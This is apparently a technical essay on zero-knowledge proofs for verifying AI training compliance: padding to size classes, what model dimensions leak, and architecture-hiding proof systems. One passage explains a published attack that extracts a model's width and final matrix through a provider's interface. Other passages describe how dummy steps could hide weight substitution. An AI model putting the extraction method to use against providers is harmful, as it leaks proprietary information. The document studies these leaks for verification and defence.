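A developer may have good reason to hide a fact from others even if the AI Office knows it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want their scheme to be useful for international agreements as well as domestic regulation. Under an international agreement, the inspector could come from a rival state, and Article 78 would not bind that inspector. The agreement could include its own confidentiality rules, but a government might break them if a secret gave it a strategic advantage.

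The scheme also has the developer post commitments on a public ledger during training. Unless the developer groups them under one hash per step, anyone can count the layers, including competitors outside the agreement. Until the designers specify such grouping, their comparison with confidential filings doesn't fit, because the layer count may be public.

Knowing that a model has 126 layers is probably of little use by itself, since many widths are compatible with that depth. But an inspector could combine the depth with a public compute counter and a few assumptions about proportions to find the exact width of Llama 3.1 405B. The objection of Baker and colleagues therefore still applies to the scheme if the counter is public, though much less of it applies if the developer hides the counter and groups the hashes.

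### What outsiders can learn without a proof

Hiding a fact in a proof is pointless if the developer publishes it elsewhere. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the sizes of three frontier models, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Anyone can download these models' weights and read off every dimension. But OpenAI withheld the architecture, size and training compute of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023.

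Even developers who plan to publish their model's architecture may need to keep it secret until release. Step proofs and ledger entries appear during training, possibly months earlier, and a competitor who learned the model's size could use that time to change its own plans. An agreement could let these developers hide the architecture during training and open the commitments on the release date.

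People can also extract facts from a finished model by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack on models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector of h numbers, where h is the model's width, by a fixed matrix with l rows and h columns. The result is a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns, and since h is much smaller than l, new lists soon become combinations of earlier ones.

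An attacker can learn a model's width by counting how many of its lists of token scores are linearly independent. If the vocabulary has five tokens and the width is two, for example, the third list is always a combination of the first two, provided those two are independent. For Llama 3.1 405B, each list contains 128,256 scores, but at most 16,384 lists can be independent. Many interfaces show only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so the attacker first has to reconstruct the full lists from many answers.

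The attack cost less than 20 dollars for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and revealed their final matrices and their widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. This suggests that they thought the leak was worth preventing, though exposing a layer of weights may have worried them more than exposing the width.

The attack gives the width but not the depth. The length of a layered sumcheck proof gives the exact depth but the width only to within a factor of two, so someone with both could learn more than either reveals alone. If the depth of Llama 3.1 405B is visible and the developer has padded the other dimensions to powers of two, knowing the exact width narrows the possible parameter count from 121–482 billion to about 275–482 billion. A developer should therefore check whether customers can extract the width from the interface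 before trying to hide it in a proof.

### Writing the choice into an agreement

To check a compute limit, the inspector needs to know the limit, which run the proof covers and whether that run complied. The agreement should fix the limits in advance, because an inspector who could choose them freely could find the run's total compute by repeated halving. If the total lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the inspector might first ask whether it is below 3.2 × 10²⁵. After seven such questions, the inspector would know the total to within 2 per cent.

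Some rules require more than a yes-or-no answer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a proof that reveals only short fingerprints, budgets and whether the developer followed the agreed policy. If an inspector needs figures, the developer can disclose coarse counters using homomorphic commitments, which the inspector can add up without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose a developer commits to 3.0, 0.6 and 0.2 × 10²⁵ operations for three stages of training. The inspector combines the commitments, and the developer opens only the sum, 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the inspector doesn't learn how the developer divided the work among the stages.

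Committing to each fact separately would also help with disputes. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access. A developer with separate commitments can reveal the step count in such a dispute and keep the widths hidden. With a single hash of the whole specification, the developer would have to reveal everything or produce another proof. The separate commitments need blinding because a layer count is easy to guess.

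The choice of inspector also affects how much a developer can safely disclose. Baker and colleagues expect developers to trust a third party more readily than a rival state, but note that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. For proofs, a third party could receive the detailed figures and tell the states only whether the developer complied.

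The table below applies to a developer who keeps the weights private and has to prove compliance with a compute limit. The "must" entries for the AI Office and downstream providers follow the EU form, and those for the AI Office apply on request. The other entries are recommendations. A rival state can read anything public, so its column is never stricter than the public one.

| Fact | EU AI Office | Inspector from a rival state | Downstream providers | Public |
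|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Must: two significant figures | Must: only whether the run complied | May: whether the run complied | May: whether the run complied |
| Parameters | Must: two significant figures | May: broad range | Must: broad range | May: broad range |
| Training tokens | Must: two significant figures | May: broad range | May: broad range | May: broad range |
| Number of steps | May | May: if the inspector samples steps | Hide | Hide |
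| Layer count | May | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Widths | May: in an investigation | Hide | Hide | Hide |
| Expert structure | May: in an investigation | May: only that the model uses experts | May: only that the model uses experts | May: only that the model uses experts |
| Precision | May | May: if the format is common | May: if the format is common | May: if the format is common |

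## Padding a proof to a standard size

A developer can hide the size of a computation by adding dummy work to it. Suppose an agreement includes a public list of standard sizes, or size classes, and every developer pads their run to the next size on the list. All runs in a class then have the same circuit, verifying key and proof length, so an inspector can learn a run's size class from these but not its exact size. The padding factor, which is the size of the padded computation divided by the size of the real one, measures the added work.

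One step of linear regression with 1,000 examples and 20 features needs 40,020 constraints. If the standard size is 1,024 examples and 32 features, the developer adds 24 examples and 12 features that consist only of zeros. The prediction and the correct answer for a zero example are both zero, so the example has no error and adds nothing to the gradient. The gradient for a zero feature's weight is always zero, so the weight stays at its starting value. The padded step has 65,568 constraints, 1.64 times as many, and 8,192 different combinations of example count and feature count would lead to the same circuit.

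The update also divides by the number of examples. If the circuit divided by 1,024 instead of 1,000, every step would be 2.3 per cent too small. The witness therefore has to include the number of real examples, and the circuit has to check that this number is correct.

### Padding a language model

To pad a model's width, the developer adds rows and columns of zeros to the weight matrices, which makes the extra activations zero too. These zeros can still affect normalization. RMSNorm divides each activation by the root mean square. If the developer pads a width of 12,288 to 16,384, the sum of squares stays the same but the mean falls by a quarter, so the results are 15 per cent too large unless the circuit uses the real width. With LayerNorm, subtracting the average would also turn the padded zeros into other numbers, so the circuit has to exclude them from the calculation and set them back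 to zero.

Dummy vocabulary entries cause a different problem because they change the probabilities of the real tokens. A model calculates each token's probability by taking the exponential of its score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of zero is one, so a dummy token with a score of zero still adds to the sum. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of 67 per cent. Adding a dummy token with a score of zero reduces this to 61 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B would need 2,816 dummy tokens to reach the next power of two, and the circuit would have to leave all of them out of the sum.

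Adding depth is easier because each transformer block adds its result to its input. A block whose weights are all zero adds nothing, so it outputs its input unchanged. It stays that way during training because all its gradients are zero. If a developer set only the final matrix of each half of the block to zero, the block would still copy its input at first. But the activations reaching those matrices would not be zero, so the next update would change the matrices and turn the padding block into a working layer.

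A dummy training step has to leave the weights unchanged. Running a step on an empty batch doesn't achieve this, because common optimizers keep moving the weights in the direction of earlier updates, and many also shrink every weight slightly. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by a millionth. Padding a run from 930,000 steps to 2²⁰ adds about 119,000 dummy steps, which would shrink the weights by 11 per cent. The circuit therefore needs a switch that, on dummy steps, copies the weights and the optimizer's internal state unchanged and does not advance the learning-rate schedule.

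To pad the data, the developer adds empty records. The loss that Liang and colleagues use already includes a mask of zeros and ones that marks which tokens count. The mask excludes prompts when a developer fine-tunes a model on pairs of prompts and answers, but it can exclude empty records in the same way. Padding at the end of a text does not affect the real tokens if the model compares each token only with earlier ones.

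### What the circuit has to check

Dummy work can let a dishonest developer hide real work or skip checks. Penumbra, a private payment system, had a flaw of this kind. Its circuit accepted dummy spends with a value of zero and skipped several checks for them. According to Zellic's *Arbitrary balance via dummy spend*, one of these was the check that the claimed balance matched the amount spent. In a demonstration, spending nothing increased an account's balance by a million units. Zellic recommended that dummies skip only the check that the spent item exists, and Penumbra Labs has fixed the flaw.

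The equivalent in training would be a dummy step that skips the check on the update rule. The developer could train the model on an undeclared cluster, replace the weights during a "dummy" step, and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the circuit can use the same equation for both kinds of step:

w′ = w − s × u, with s × (1 − s) = 0.

Here, u is the optimizer's update, and s is a private flag that is 1 for a real step and 0 for a dummy. Without the second equation, a developer could set s to 100 and take a step with a hundred times the declared learning rate. The optimizer's state needs a similar rule.

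Flags add few constraints to the circuit. In the regression example, the circuit can multiply each example's error by its flag, so that nothing in a dummy example can affect the weights. This takes one constraint per example, and checking the flag takes another, so 1,024 examples need 2,048 extra constraints, or about 3 per cent of the padded circuit.

Processor proofs have similar rules. According to Nexus' *Proving*, each row of its zkVM's trace must be either exactly one instruction or padding, and no real row may follow a padding row. The check that each instruction follows from the previous one doesn't apply to padding rows, so without this ordering rule, a padding row in the middle of a program could hide a jump to a different instruction.

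The flags that mark layers as dummies have to stay the same throughout the run. Otherwise, a developer could mark a layer as a dummy for 900,000 steps, load it with weights from a different run, and then switch it on, unless the circuit also forced the layer's weights to be zero while it was off.

Whether the circuit has to count the real operations depends on the limit. The training run of Llama 3.1 405B has about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations when padded to powers of two. If the limit is 10²⁶, the developer can prove compliance from the padded size alone, because the run would comply even if all the dummy work were real. If the limit is 4 × 10²⁵, the padded run exceeds it although the real one doesn't, so the circuit has to use the flags to add up the real operations privately and ensure that any operation it doesn't count has no effect.

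When a proof allows dummy steps, its public step count is an upper bound on the number of real steps. A proof with room for 2²⁰ steps shows that the developer took at most 1,048,576, which is useful for proving compliance with a limit on training. It provides no evidence that the developer carried out at least 10,000 steps of safety training, because every step could be a dummy. To show that, the developer can add up the flags inside the proof and prove that the total is at least 10,000. The circuit would also need to enforce a minimum learning rate, because a real step with a learning rate of zero leaves the model unchanged, just as a dummy step does.

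### Padding and random checks

The inspector must not be able to tell dummy items from real ones. Cryptocurrencies achieve this by using one circuit for both. *zip 0224* describes Zcash's Orchard design, in which each action spends one note and creates one, and either can be a dummy. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal similarly uses a "phantom input" to fill the second place in a two-input circuit when a payment spends only one real note.

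With sampled-step proofs, the random draws can reveal how much of a run is padding. The training text of Llama 3.1 405B fills about 1.9 billion records of 8,192 tokens. If the developer pads the data tree to 2³¹ records, about 11 per cent of them are empty. An inspector who draws 1,000 records and can see which are empty can estimate the number of real records to within about 1 per cent. The developer therefore has to prove facts about the sampled records without revealing whether they are real.

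Dummy steps also make sampling less effective. If only one step in ten is real and 1 per cent of the real steps are false, the inspector needs about 3,000 random draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, compared with 300 in a run without dummies. An agreement that allows a lot of padding should require either more draws or a proof of the complete run.

### How much larger the computation becomes

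Rounding one dimension up to a power of two at most doubles it. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the padding factor is 2ᵘ, with u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average is

∫₀¹ 2ᵘ du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

The padding factors for independent dimensions multiply. Padding the depth, width and feed-forward width separately gives a combined factor of up to 8, and about 3 on average. If the batch size and number of steps also need padding, the maximum is 32 and the average is about 6.2.

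Llama 3.1 405B needs less padding than average because several of its dimensions are already powers of two:

| Quantity | Real | Padded | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 126 | 128 | 1.02 |
| Width | 16,384 | 16,384 | 1 |
| Outputs of each key or value matrix | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Feed-forward width | 53,248 | 65,536 | 1.23 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 131,072 | 1.02 |
| **Parameters** | **405.9 billion** | **489.6 billion** | **1.21** |
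| Steps of 2²⁴ tokens | 930,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.13 |
| **Training operations** | **3.8 × 10²⁵** | **5.2 × 10²⁵** | **1.36** |

Nearly all the added parameters come from the feed-forward matrices, which hold 81 per cent of the weights. In return, an inspector who sees only the padded dimensions can tell only that the parameter count is between about 63 and 490 billion.

Some developers already do part of the extra proving work that this padding requires. The system by Liang and colleagues pads every table to a power of two, and proving work grows in proportion to the padded length, so a 16,384 × 53,248 matrix takes as much work as a 16,384 × 65,536 one. Padding the feed-forward width to 65,536 therefore adds no proving work, but to hide the real width the developer also has to stop publishing it. A developer who knows the size classes before training could also choose dimensions that fill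 them, so that the extra entries hold real weights instead of padding.

### Choosing the size classes

Encrypted files pose the same problem, because a file's length can identify it even to someone who can't read it. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) measures what a padding rule reveals as the number of bits needed to specify one padded size. A rule that can produce R sizes reveals log₂ R bits, rounded up, so a rule that pads everything to one size reveals 0 bits.

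"Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs" proposes Padmé, a rule that adds less padding than rounding up to a power of two. For a length L, let E be log₂ L rounded down, and let S be the number of binary digits in E. Padmé rounds L up to the next multiple of 2^(E − S). For example, if L is 129, then E is 7, which is 111 in binary, so S is 3. Padmé therefore rounds 129 up to a multiple of 2⁴, or 16, which gives 144.

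Nikitin and colleagues state that Padmé adds less than 12 per cent to a file's length, with a worst case of 11.1 per cent when 9 bytes are padded to 10. Padding 129 bytes to 144 adds 11.6 per cent, so their worst case is slightly wrong, but the 12 per cent bound holds. For a large length L, the maximum increase is roughly 1/(2 log₂ L).

Padmé does not work well for model dimensions. It would round the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B up to 128 and its vocabulary up to 129,024, at a padding factor of only 1.016. But it would leave the feed-forward width of 53,248 and the width of 16,384 unchanged. Between 32,768 and 65,536, Padmé rounds up to multiples of 2,048, and 53,248 is already a multiple of 2,048. Developers usually choose widths that are multiples of 1,024, and Padmé leaves all of these unchanged up to 32,768.

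An agreement could instead pad the total number of training operations. The table compares three policies for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, where the single class has a size of 10²⁶:

| Policy | Largest padding factor | Factor for Llama 3.1 405B | Classes in this range | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 2 | 1.02 | 4 | 2 |
| Padmé | 1.008 | Under 1.01 | 418 | 9 |
| One class | 10 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 |

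With a single size class, the padding factor is the size of the largest permitted run divided by the size of the actual one, so it is largest for the smallest developers. Llama 3.1 405B needs unusually little padding to reach a power of two, because its 3.8 × 10²⁵ training FLOP is just below 2⁸⁵.

If the inspector initially knows nothing about the size, Padmé reveals at most twice as many bits as padding to powers of two. For all sizes up to 2⁸⁷, Padmé reveals 13 bits and powers of two reveal 7. But if the inspector already knows that the run is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, Padmé reveals 9 more bits and powers of two reveal only 2.

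Padding protects a run only if other runs fall into the same class. Nikitin and colleagues tested Padmé on 56,000 Ubuntu software packages and found that it reduced the share with a unique size from 83 to 3 per cent. There are far fewer frontier training runs. If 30 of them were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, only about one pair would share a Padmé class, whereas each of the four power-of-two classes would contain several runs. With so few runs, the extra padding that coarse classes require gives much better protection.

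The boundaries should also match the legal thresholds. One power-of-two class covers 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ would comply with a limit of 10²⁶, but its padded size would not show this. An agreement with that limit should make 10²⁶ one of its standard sizes.

These figures assume that the inspector sees only the total, which requires an architecture-private proof. If the developer pads each dimension separately, the inspector learns the size class of each one. For example, if depths range from 33 to 256, widths from 4,097 to 32,768, and feed-forward widths from two to four times the width, padding to powers of two gives three classes for depth, three for width and two for the feed-forward width relative to the width. That makes 18 combinations, or 5 bits, not counting any information about the length of the run.

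### Provers that skip zeros

Padding with zeros can hide the size in the transcript but still reveal it through timing. *ZK-Value* (2026), on proofs of how much each training example is worth, describes a sumcheck prover that skips multiplications by zero. Its messages are bit-for-bit identical to those of a prover that does every multiplication, so the inspector's check is unchanged. The time saved depends on what share of the table is zero. *ZK-Value* notes that earlier machine-learning provers used the same technique for the zeros that padding adds when it rounds matrix dimensions up to powers of two.

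Suppose proving time is proportional to the number of non-zero weights, and a model that fills the size class takes 100 minutes. Llama 3.1 405B, padded to 490 billion parameters, would take 83 minutes, and the smallest model in the class would take 13. An inspector who can time the prover and knows the hardware could recover most of the size information that the padding hides. This happens because the prover skips zeros, which also linked proving time to payment amounts in the Zcash timing experiment.

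A developer can turn off this optimization, which increases computation by the full padding factor. Allen and colleagues describe a more general tradeoff in which stronger privacy for the model leaves fewer opportunities to use its structure to speed up the proof. If the inspector can't watch the machines, the developer can instead skip the zeros and deliver the proof at a fixed time. The padding then adds waiting time but little computation.

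Some systems avoid storing the padding. *Jagged Polynomial Commitments* (Hemo, Jue and colleagues, 2025) considers zkVMs that record a program's execution in tables of different heights, one for each processor instruction. According to documentation by Succinct, the company behind the method, the prover commits only to the real data, and the padded tables exist only as a mathematical description. According to a summary of the paper, the prover sends the real heights in the clear. An inspector could then see how often the program used each kind of instruction, even though the proof refers to padded tables. LambdaClass' *Our Succinct explanation of jagged polynomial commitments* mentions that the prover can commit to the heights instead. With blinding, this could hide the individual heights, but the developer would still have to pad the total amount of data.

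### Hiding size without a maximum

In *Hiding the Input-Size in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Lindell, Nissim and Orlandi point out two basic drawbacks of padding. The parties must agree on an upper bound in advance, and the work required depends on that bound instead of the real size. For frontier training, the first drawback is minor because a limit on compute already provides a bound. The second is the reason to look for alternatives.

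Cryptographers long believed that two parties can't compute something useful together while hiding the size of their inputs. Lindell and colleagues show that one party can hide theirs for every function whose output has a fixed length, such as a yes or a no. Their method uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Applied to an inspection, it would work like this:

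1. The inspector encrypts their input and sends it to the developer.
2. The developer combines it with their own private input, of any length, and computes the encrypted answer.
3. The inspector decrypts the answer, which has the same length however large the developer's input was.

The encryption must also hide which computation the developer carried out. This version is secure only if both parties follow the protocol, because a dishonest developer could encrypt the word "yes" and send it back.

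*Executable Proofs, Input-Size Hiding Secure Computation and a New Ideal World*, by Chase, Ostrovsky and Visconti, extends the result to parties who cheat. The usual definition of security requires a simulator that can write out the cheater's input. If inputs have no maximum length, a short program can stand for an input too large for any efficient simulator to write out, such as the set of all 300-digit binary numbers that end in zero. Meeting the usual definition would require a way to prove that the input is not too long, which Chase and colleagues think is unlikely to exist under standard assumptions. They change the definition so that a party can supply a short description of the input and a circuit that produces each answer and evidence that it is correct. Under this definition, one party can hide the size of their input for every two-party function with a fixed output length.

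Hiding both sizes is harder, and Lindell and colleagues prove that it is impossible for some functions, including finding the items two lists have in common. To hide both lengths, the messages would have to stay short for lists of any length, but finding the common items takes more communication as the lists grow. This could matter if an inspector had a secret list of forbidden records and wanted to check a developer's private dataset against it. One of them would have to reveal the length of their list, or both would have to accept a maximum length and pad their lists to it.

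Shinagawa, Nuida and colleagues prove in *Size-Hiding Computation for Multiple Parties* that no general method can hide two or more sizes for every function, regardless of the number of parties. But some functions, such as comparing two numbers and computing an average, need so little communication that both sizes can stay hidden, according to Lindell and colleagues. Developers who wanted to prove a combined total without revealing their individual sizes would therefore need a protocol designed for that purpose.

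*Black box non black box zero knowledge* (2022) notes that constructions that hide input size typically use Merkle trees. The root of such a tree, like a recursive proof of training, has a fixed length without any padding. Lindell and colleagues leave response time out of their model, so the time a party takes to answer could still reveal the size of its input.

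## Proving training without publishing the architecture

Padding hides how large a model is, but an inspector with the circuit can still see which operations the model uses and how they connect. To hide this too, a developer can use an architecture-private proof. They encode the architecture as data, publish a commitment to it, and prove that the computation followed the committed description. The public circuit is then the same for many models.

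The developer also has to prove that the committed data describes a valid network of an allowed kind, because an inspector can't read a hidden circuit, as they could a public one, to check that it computes a training step. A hidden circuit might ignore the training data and output whatever weights the developer likes.

### Hiding the wiring of a circuit

In 1976, Leslie Valiant designed a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that can simulate any circuit with up to n gates. Control bits set its programmable gates and the switches between them, determining what each gate computes and where its inputs come from. If the control bits are part of the witness, the inspector learns only n. Valiant's construction needs roughly 5 × n × log₂ n gates. Every design needs a logarithmic factor, because the control bits must specify which of up to n earlier values each gate uses. With n = 2³⁹, enough for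 the multiplications in a one-token pass of Llama 3.1 405B, the universal circuit would be almost 200 times as large as the original.

Special-purpose designs avoid most of this overhead. In 2020, Zhang, Fang and colleagues presented zkDT, a design for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. The developer commits to the whole tree and proves that the path from the first test to the answer follows it. Paths differ in length, so the developer pads them to a fixed maximum. The inspector therefore learns an upper bound on the tree's depth but not which tests it contains. This doesn't carry over to neural networks, because nearly every operation contributes to the output, so there is no single short path to pad.

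The amount of wiring to hide in a neural network depends on the size of the operations it connects. A forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B on one token takes 404 billion multiplications. Recording the two inputs of each would take about 4 terabytes, five times as much as the weights, because naming one value among 800 billion takes 40 bits. But the same pass contains only 883 products with weight matrices, and recording which matrices go into each would take less than 3 kilobytes, not counting attention.

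### Committing to a convolutional network

Guo and colleagues hide the structure of convolutional networks. They start from the form of circuit that Groth16 uses, called a rank-one constraint system or R1CS. Three matrices, A, B and C, record which values appear in the three sums of each constraint. If z is the list of all values in the computation, the developer has to show that

(Az) ∘ (Bz) = Cz,

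where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The three matrices contain the complete wiring of the circuit. In an ordinary proof they are public, whereas in an architecture-private proof the developer publishes only commitments to them. Changing a layer's stride from 1 to 2 then changes the hidden matrices but not the public part of the proof.

A dishonest developer could put anything in hidden matrices. Suppose a tiny network computes v = w × x and then y = v × v. If the developer replaces the second constraint with 0 × 0 = 0, every value of y satisfies the constraints, so the developer can claim any output. Guo and colleagues therefore add a proof of functional relation, which shows that the committed architecture is valid. One simple rule would prevent the substitution. It numbers the values in the order of computation and requires each constraint to define one new value from earlier ones,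 so that the inputs and weights determine the output. The rule only restricts where the matrices may have non-zero entries, so a developer can prove that the matrices follow it without opening the commitments.

Ordinary R1CS is inefficient for neural networks because multiplying two k × k matrices takes k³ constraints, and the R1CS matrices A, B and C need a row for each constraint. Guo and colleagues generalize it to parametrized R1CS (pR1CS), which makes it easier to commit to an architecture. They report that proving a matrix multiplication with pR1CS is at least three times as fast.

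When they proved 64 predictions by the image classifier VGG16 together, their prover was 30 per cent slower than the fastest earlier scheme, which publishes the architecture, and 2.3 times as fast as zkCNN. Allen and colleagues expect hiding the architecture to make constraint systems more complex, but the effect here is small. Batching probably helps, since the 64 predictions share one architecture and the developer may need to prove its validity only once, so the overhead could be larger for a single prediction. Training would suit this approach well in one respect, because a run uses the same architecture for hundreds of thousands of steps.

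### Proving that a hidden proof was correct

Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, treat a network as a graph of matrix operations. Consider a layer that computes Y = sigmoid(WX + B), where sigmoid is a function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Their system, Evalyn, works backwards from the output:

1. The developer starts with a claim about the output Y.
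2. They reduce it to a claim about the sum WX + B, and then to claims about W, X and B.
3. X is the output of the previous layer, so they repeat the procedure there, until only claims about the network's input and its committed weights remain.
4. They open the commitments to settle these last claims.

The transcript of these reductions follows the graph, so an inspector who read it would learn the architecture. The developer therefore keeps the transcript private and sends a second, recursive proof that the first proof is correct.

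The code published with *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* includes a test on a network with 1,024 identical layers and about 1.07 billion parameters. With 8-bit weights and 64 virtual processors, proving one forward pass took 2,091 seconds, about 590 times the 3.5 seconds needed to compute it. The proof is 99 kilobytes, and the inspector can check it in 0.17 seconds. Just over half the proving time went into the second proof and the related check on the random challenges. Both used a Groth16 prover that ran without parallel processing, so a parallel version should be faster.

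In the test, the developer committed to the network's structure in 747 seconds and, separately, to its weights in 1,277 seconds. The structure stays the same during training, so the developer would need to commit to it only once, but would need a new commitment to the weights at every step because they change.

Evalyn hides the graph, but the length of its proof still reveals something about the graph's total size. The proof for a 16-layer version of the test network is about 87 kilobytes. Increasing the depth to 1,024 layers, which is six doublings, adds about 12 kilobytes, or 2 kilobytes per doubling. An inspector who knew the software and the matrix size could therefore estimate the depth to within roughly a factor of two. Estimating it without the matrix size is harder because proof length depends on the number of operations multiplied by the matrix width. Padding the number of operations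 and the matrix width to a size class would remove the signal.

Memory limits could cause another leak. The test needed 87 gigabytes of memory, and this requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The developer can reduce memory use by splitting the network into blocks and proving each one separately, but the inspector can then count the blocks unless the developer merges the proofs.

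Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit, so a reviewer should also check that the second proof uses the same circuit and verifying key for all models in a size class. Otherwise, the setup could expose a model's structure.

### Treating whole matrices as single values

Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, avoid the second proof. Their protocol, zkSMART, goes back to R1CS, but lets it describe relations between whole matrices instead of single numbers. A network with two layers and no activation functions illustrates the idea. The list of values is (X, W₁, W₂, Y₁, Y₂), and there are two constraints:

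- W₁ × X = Y₁
- W₂ × Y₁ = Y₂

The wiring matrices A, B and C each have two rows and five columns, however many weights W₁ and W₂ contain. To add a residual connection from the input to the output, the developer changes the second constraint to W₂ × Y₁ = Y₂ − X. This adds a −1 to C, but C is hidden, so the inspector can't tell whether the connection exists.

Cong and colleagues report that zkSMART produces proofs for deep networks faster than Evalyn and scales to networks of up to a billion parameters. That is about the size of the network used to test Evalyn and about 1/400 the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

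Their performance analysis assumes M matrices that all have n rows and n columns. The matrices in a language model have different shapes, and making them equal can add a lot of padding. If a developer enlarged every matrix in Llama 3.1's blocks to 65,536 × 65,536 to accommodate the feed-forward width, the blocks would have more than nine times as many entries. Cutting the matrices into tiles of 16,384 × 16,384 would add much less padding. Each block needs 16 tiles and the whole model needs 2,032, so padding the total to 2,048 gives a padding factor of 1.35. Padding each dimension to a power of two gives a slightly lower factor of 1.21, but reveals the size class of every dimension. With tiles, the inspector learns only that the model fits into 2,048 of them, and not its depth, width or vocabulary size.

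| System | What the commitment hides | What the inspector still learns | Largest network | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Layers and their order, kernel sizes, strides, residual connections | That it is a convolutional network, and a limit on its total size | VGG16, 15 million parameters | Predictions |
| Evalyn | Graph of matrix operations | Supported types of operation, and approximate total size | 1.07 billion parameters | One forward pass |
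| zkSMART | Graph of matrix operations | Supported types of operation, and approximate total size | Up to a billion parameters, according to its designers | Neural-network computations in general |

All three have to make some measure of total size public, but this can be a size class instead of the exact size.

### Why training needs a stricter check

None of these three projects reports a proof of a backward pass. The constraints shouldn't be an obstacle, since the backward pass through a matrix product is two more matrix products. It is harder to define which hidden networks are valid.

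Proving that the hidden network is a function, meaning that it has exactly one output for each input, may be enough for a prediction, but it is not enough for training. A hidden circuit could output weights that the developer trained elsewhere, without using the data, and still be a function. The developer has to prove that the hidden backward pass computes the gradients of the hidden forward pass, and that the update uses those gradients.

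This check could take fairly little computation if the wiring is described at the level of matrices. For every hidden constraint W × X = Y, there must be two others, one computing Wᵀ × G, the gradient passed back to X, and one computing G × Xᵀ, the gradient of the weights. Here G is the gradient with respect to Y, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The proof would have to show that these constraints exist and refer to the right matrices, which means checking a few thousand entries in the wiring instead of billions of weights.

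### A public checker with a private specification

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a fixed program instead of a fixed circuit. The program, the proof checker, is public and runs in a zkVM. It reads a private specification of the training procedure and checks each listed operation in turn with a specialized circuit. The inspector has only a hash of the specification.

For each layer, the specification lists the operations of the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer. The developer chooses them from a fixed vocabulary, which includes matrix products, attention, activation functions, two types of normalization and residual connections, and the checker rejects any other operation. Each entry gives the operation's dimensions, such as the number of attention heads. The specification also gives the type of GPU and the order in which it adds numbers. Since the backward pass is listed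 separately, the checker must also confirm that it matches the forward pass.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a two-layer network whose layers run on different machines. Suppose the inspector asks about the entry in row r and column j of the first layer's output. The checker then does the following:

1. It confirms that the private specification has the published hash.
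2. It checks that row r of the layer's input and column j of its weight matrix belong to the committed tensors.
3. It multiplies and adds these numbers in the order the GPU used, and compares the result with the committed output.
4. It looks up the activation function's value in a table and compares that with the committed activation.
5. It finds the same value in the message that a network device recorded between the two machines.

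The proof's public outputs are the commitments and the word "PASS". The complete check takes about 25 million constraints for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 100 sampled entries per tensor.

So far, this is only a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify the backward pass as the greatest risk, because nobody has proved it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is a transformer with a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. In one place they write more broadly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a million parameters, but Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this with Kaizen for a convolutional network with 10 million, though without hiding the architecture.

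### What the inspector can learn by asking questions

The public compute counter undermines the claim by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues that an inspector can infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale. Even without the counter, several parts of the protocol depend on the model's dimensions.

The first problem is that sampling can reveal the model's width. The inspector names a tensor, such as the output of layer 57, and picks random entries in it. To give every entry an equal chance of being picked, the inspector has to know how many rows and columns the tensor has, and the number of columns in a layer output is the model's width.

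The formal analysis in the paper's appendix suggests a partial solution: a random seed determines the positions. The inspector commits to the seed before training and reveals it only after the developer has committed to the whole run. However, the analysis lists the sampled positions as public, and these also reveal the dimensions. The protocol samples 4,605 entries per tensor by default. If their columns are spread evenly over a width of 16,384, the highest sampled column is on average about three below the true width. An inspector who rounds it up to a multiple of 1,024 will almost always get the exact width.

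To fix this, the checker can calculate the positions itself and keep them private. It hashes the seed with the sample's number, divides the result by the number of entries, and uses the remainder as the position. The number of entries comes from the private specification, which the developer can't change after seeing the seed. The checker can choose layers in the same way. The extra hash takes about 75 constraints per sample, while checking one entry of a matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B takes at least 1.5 million.

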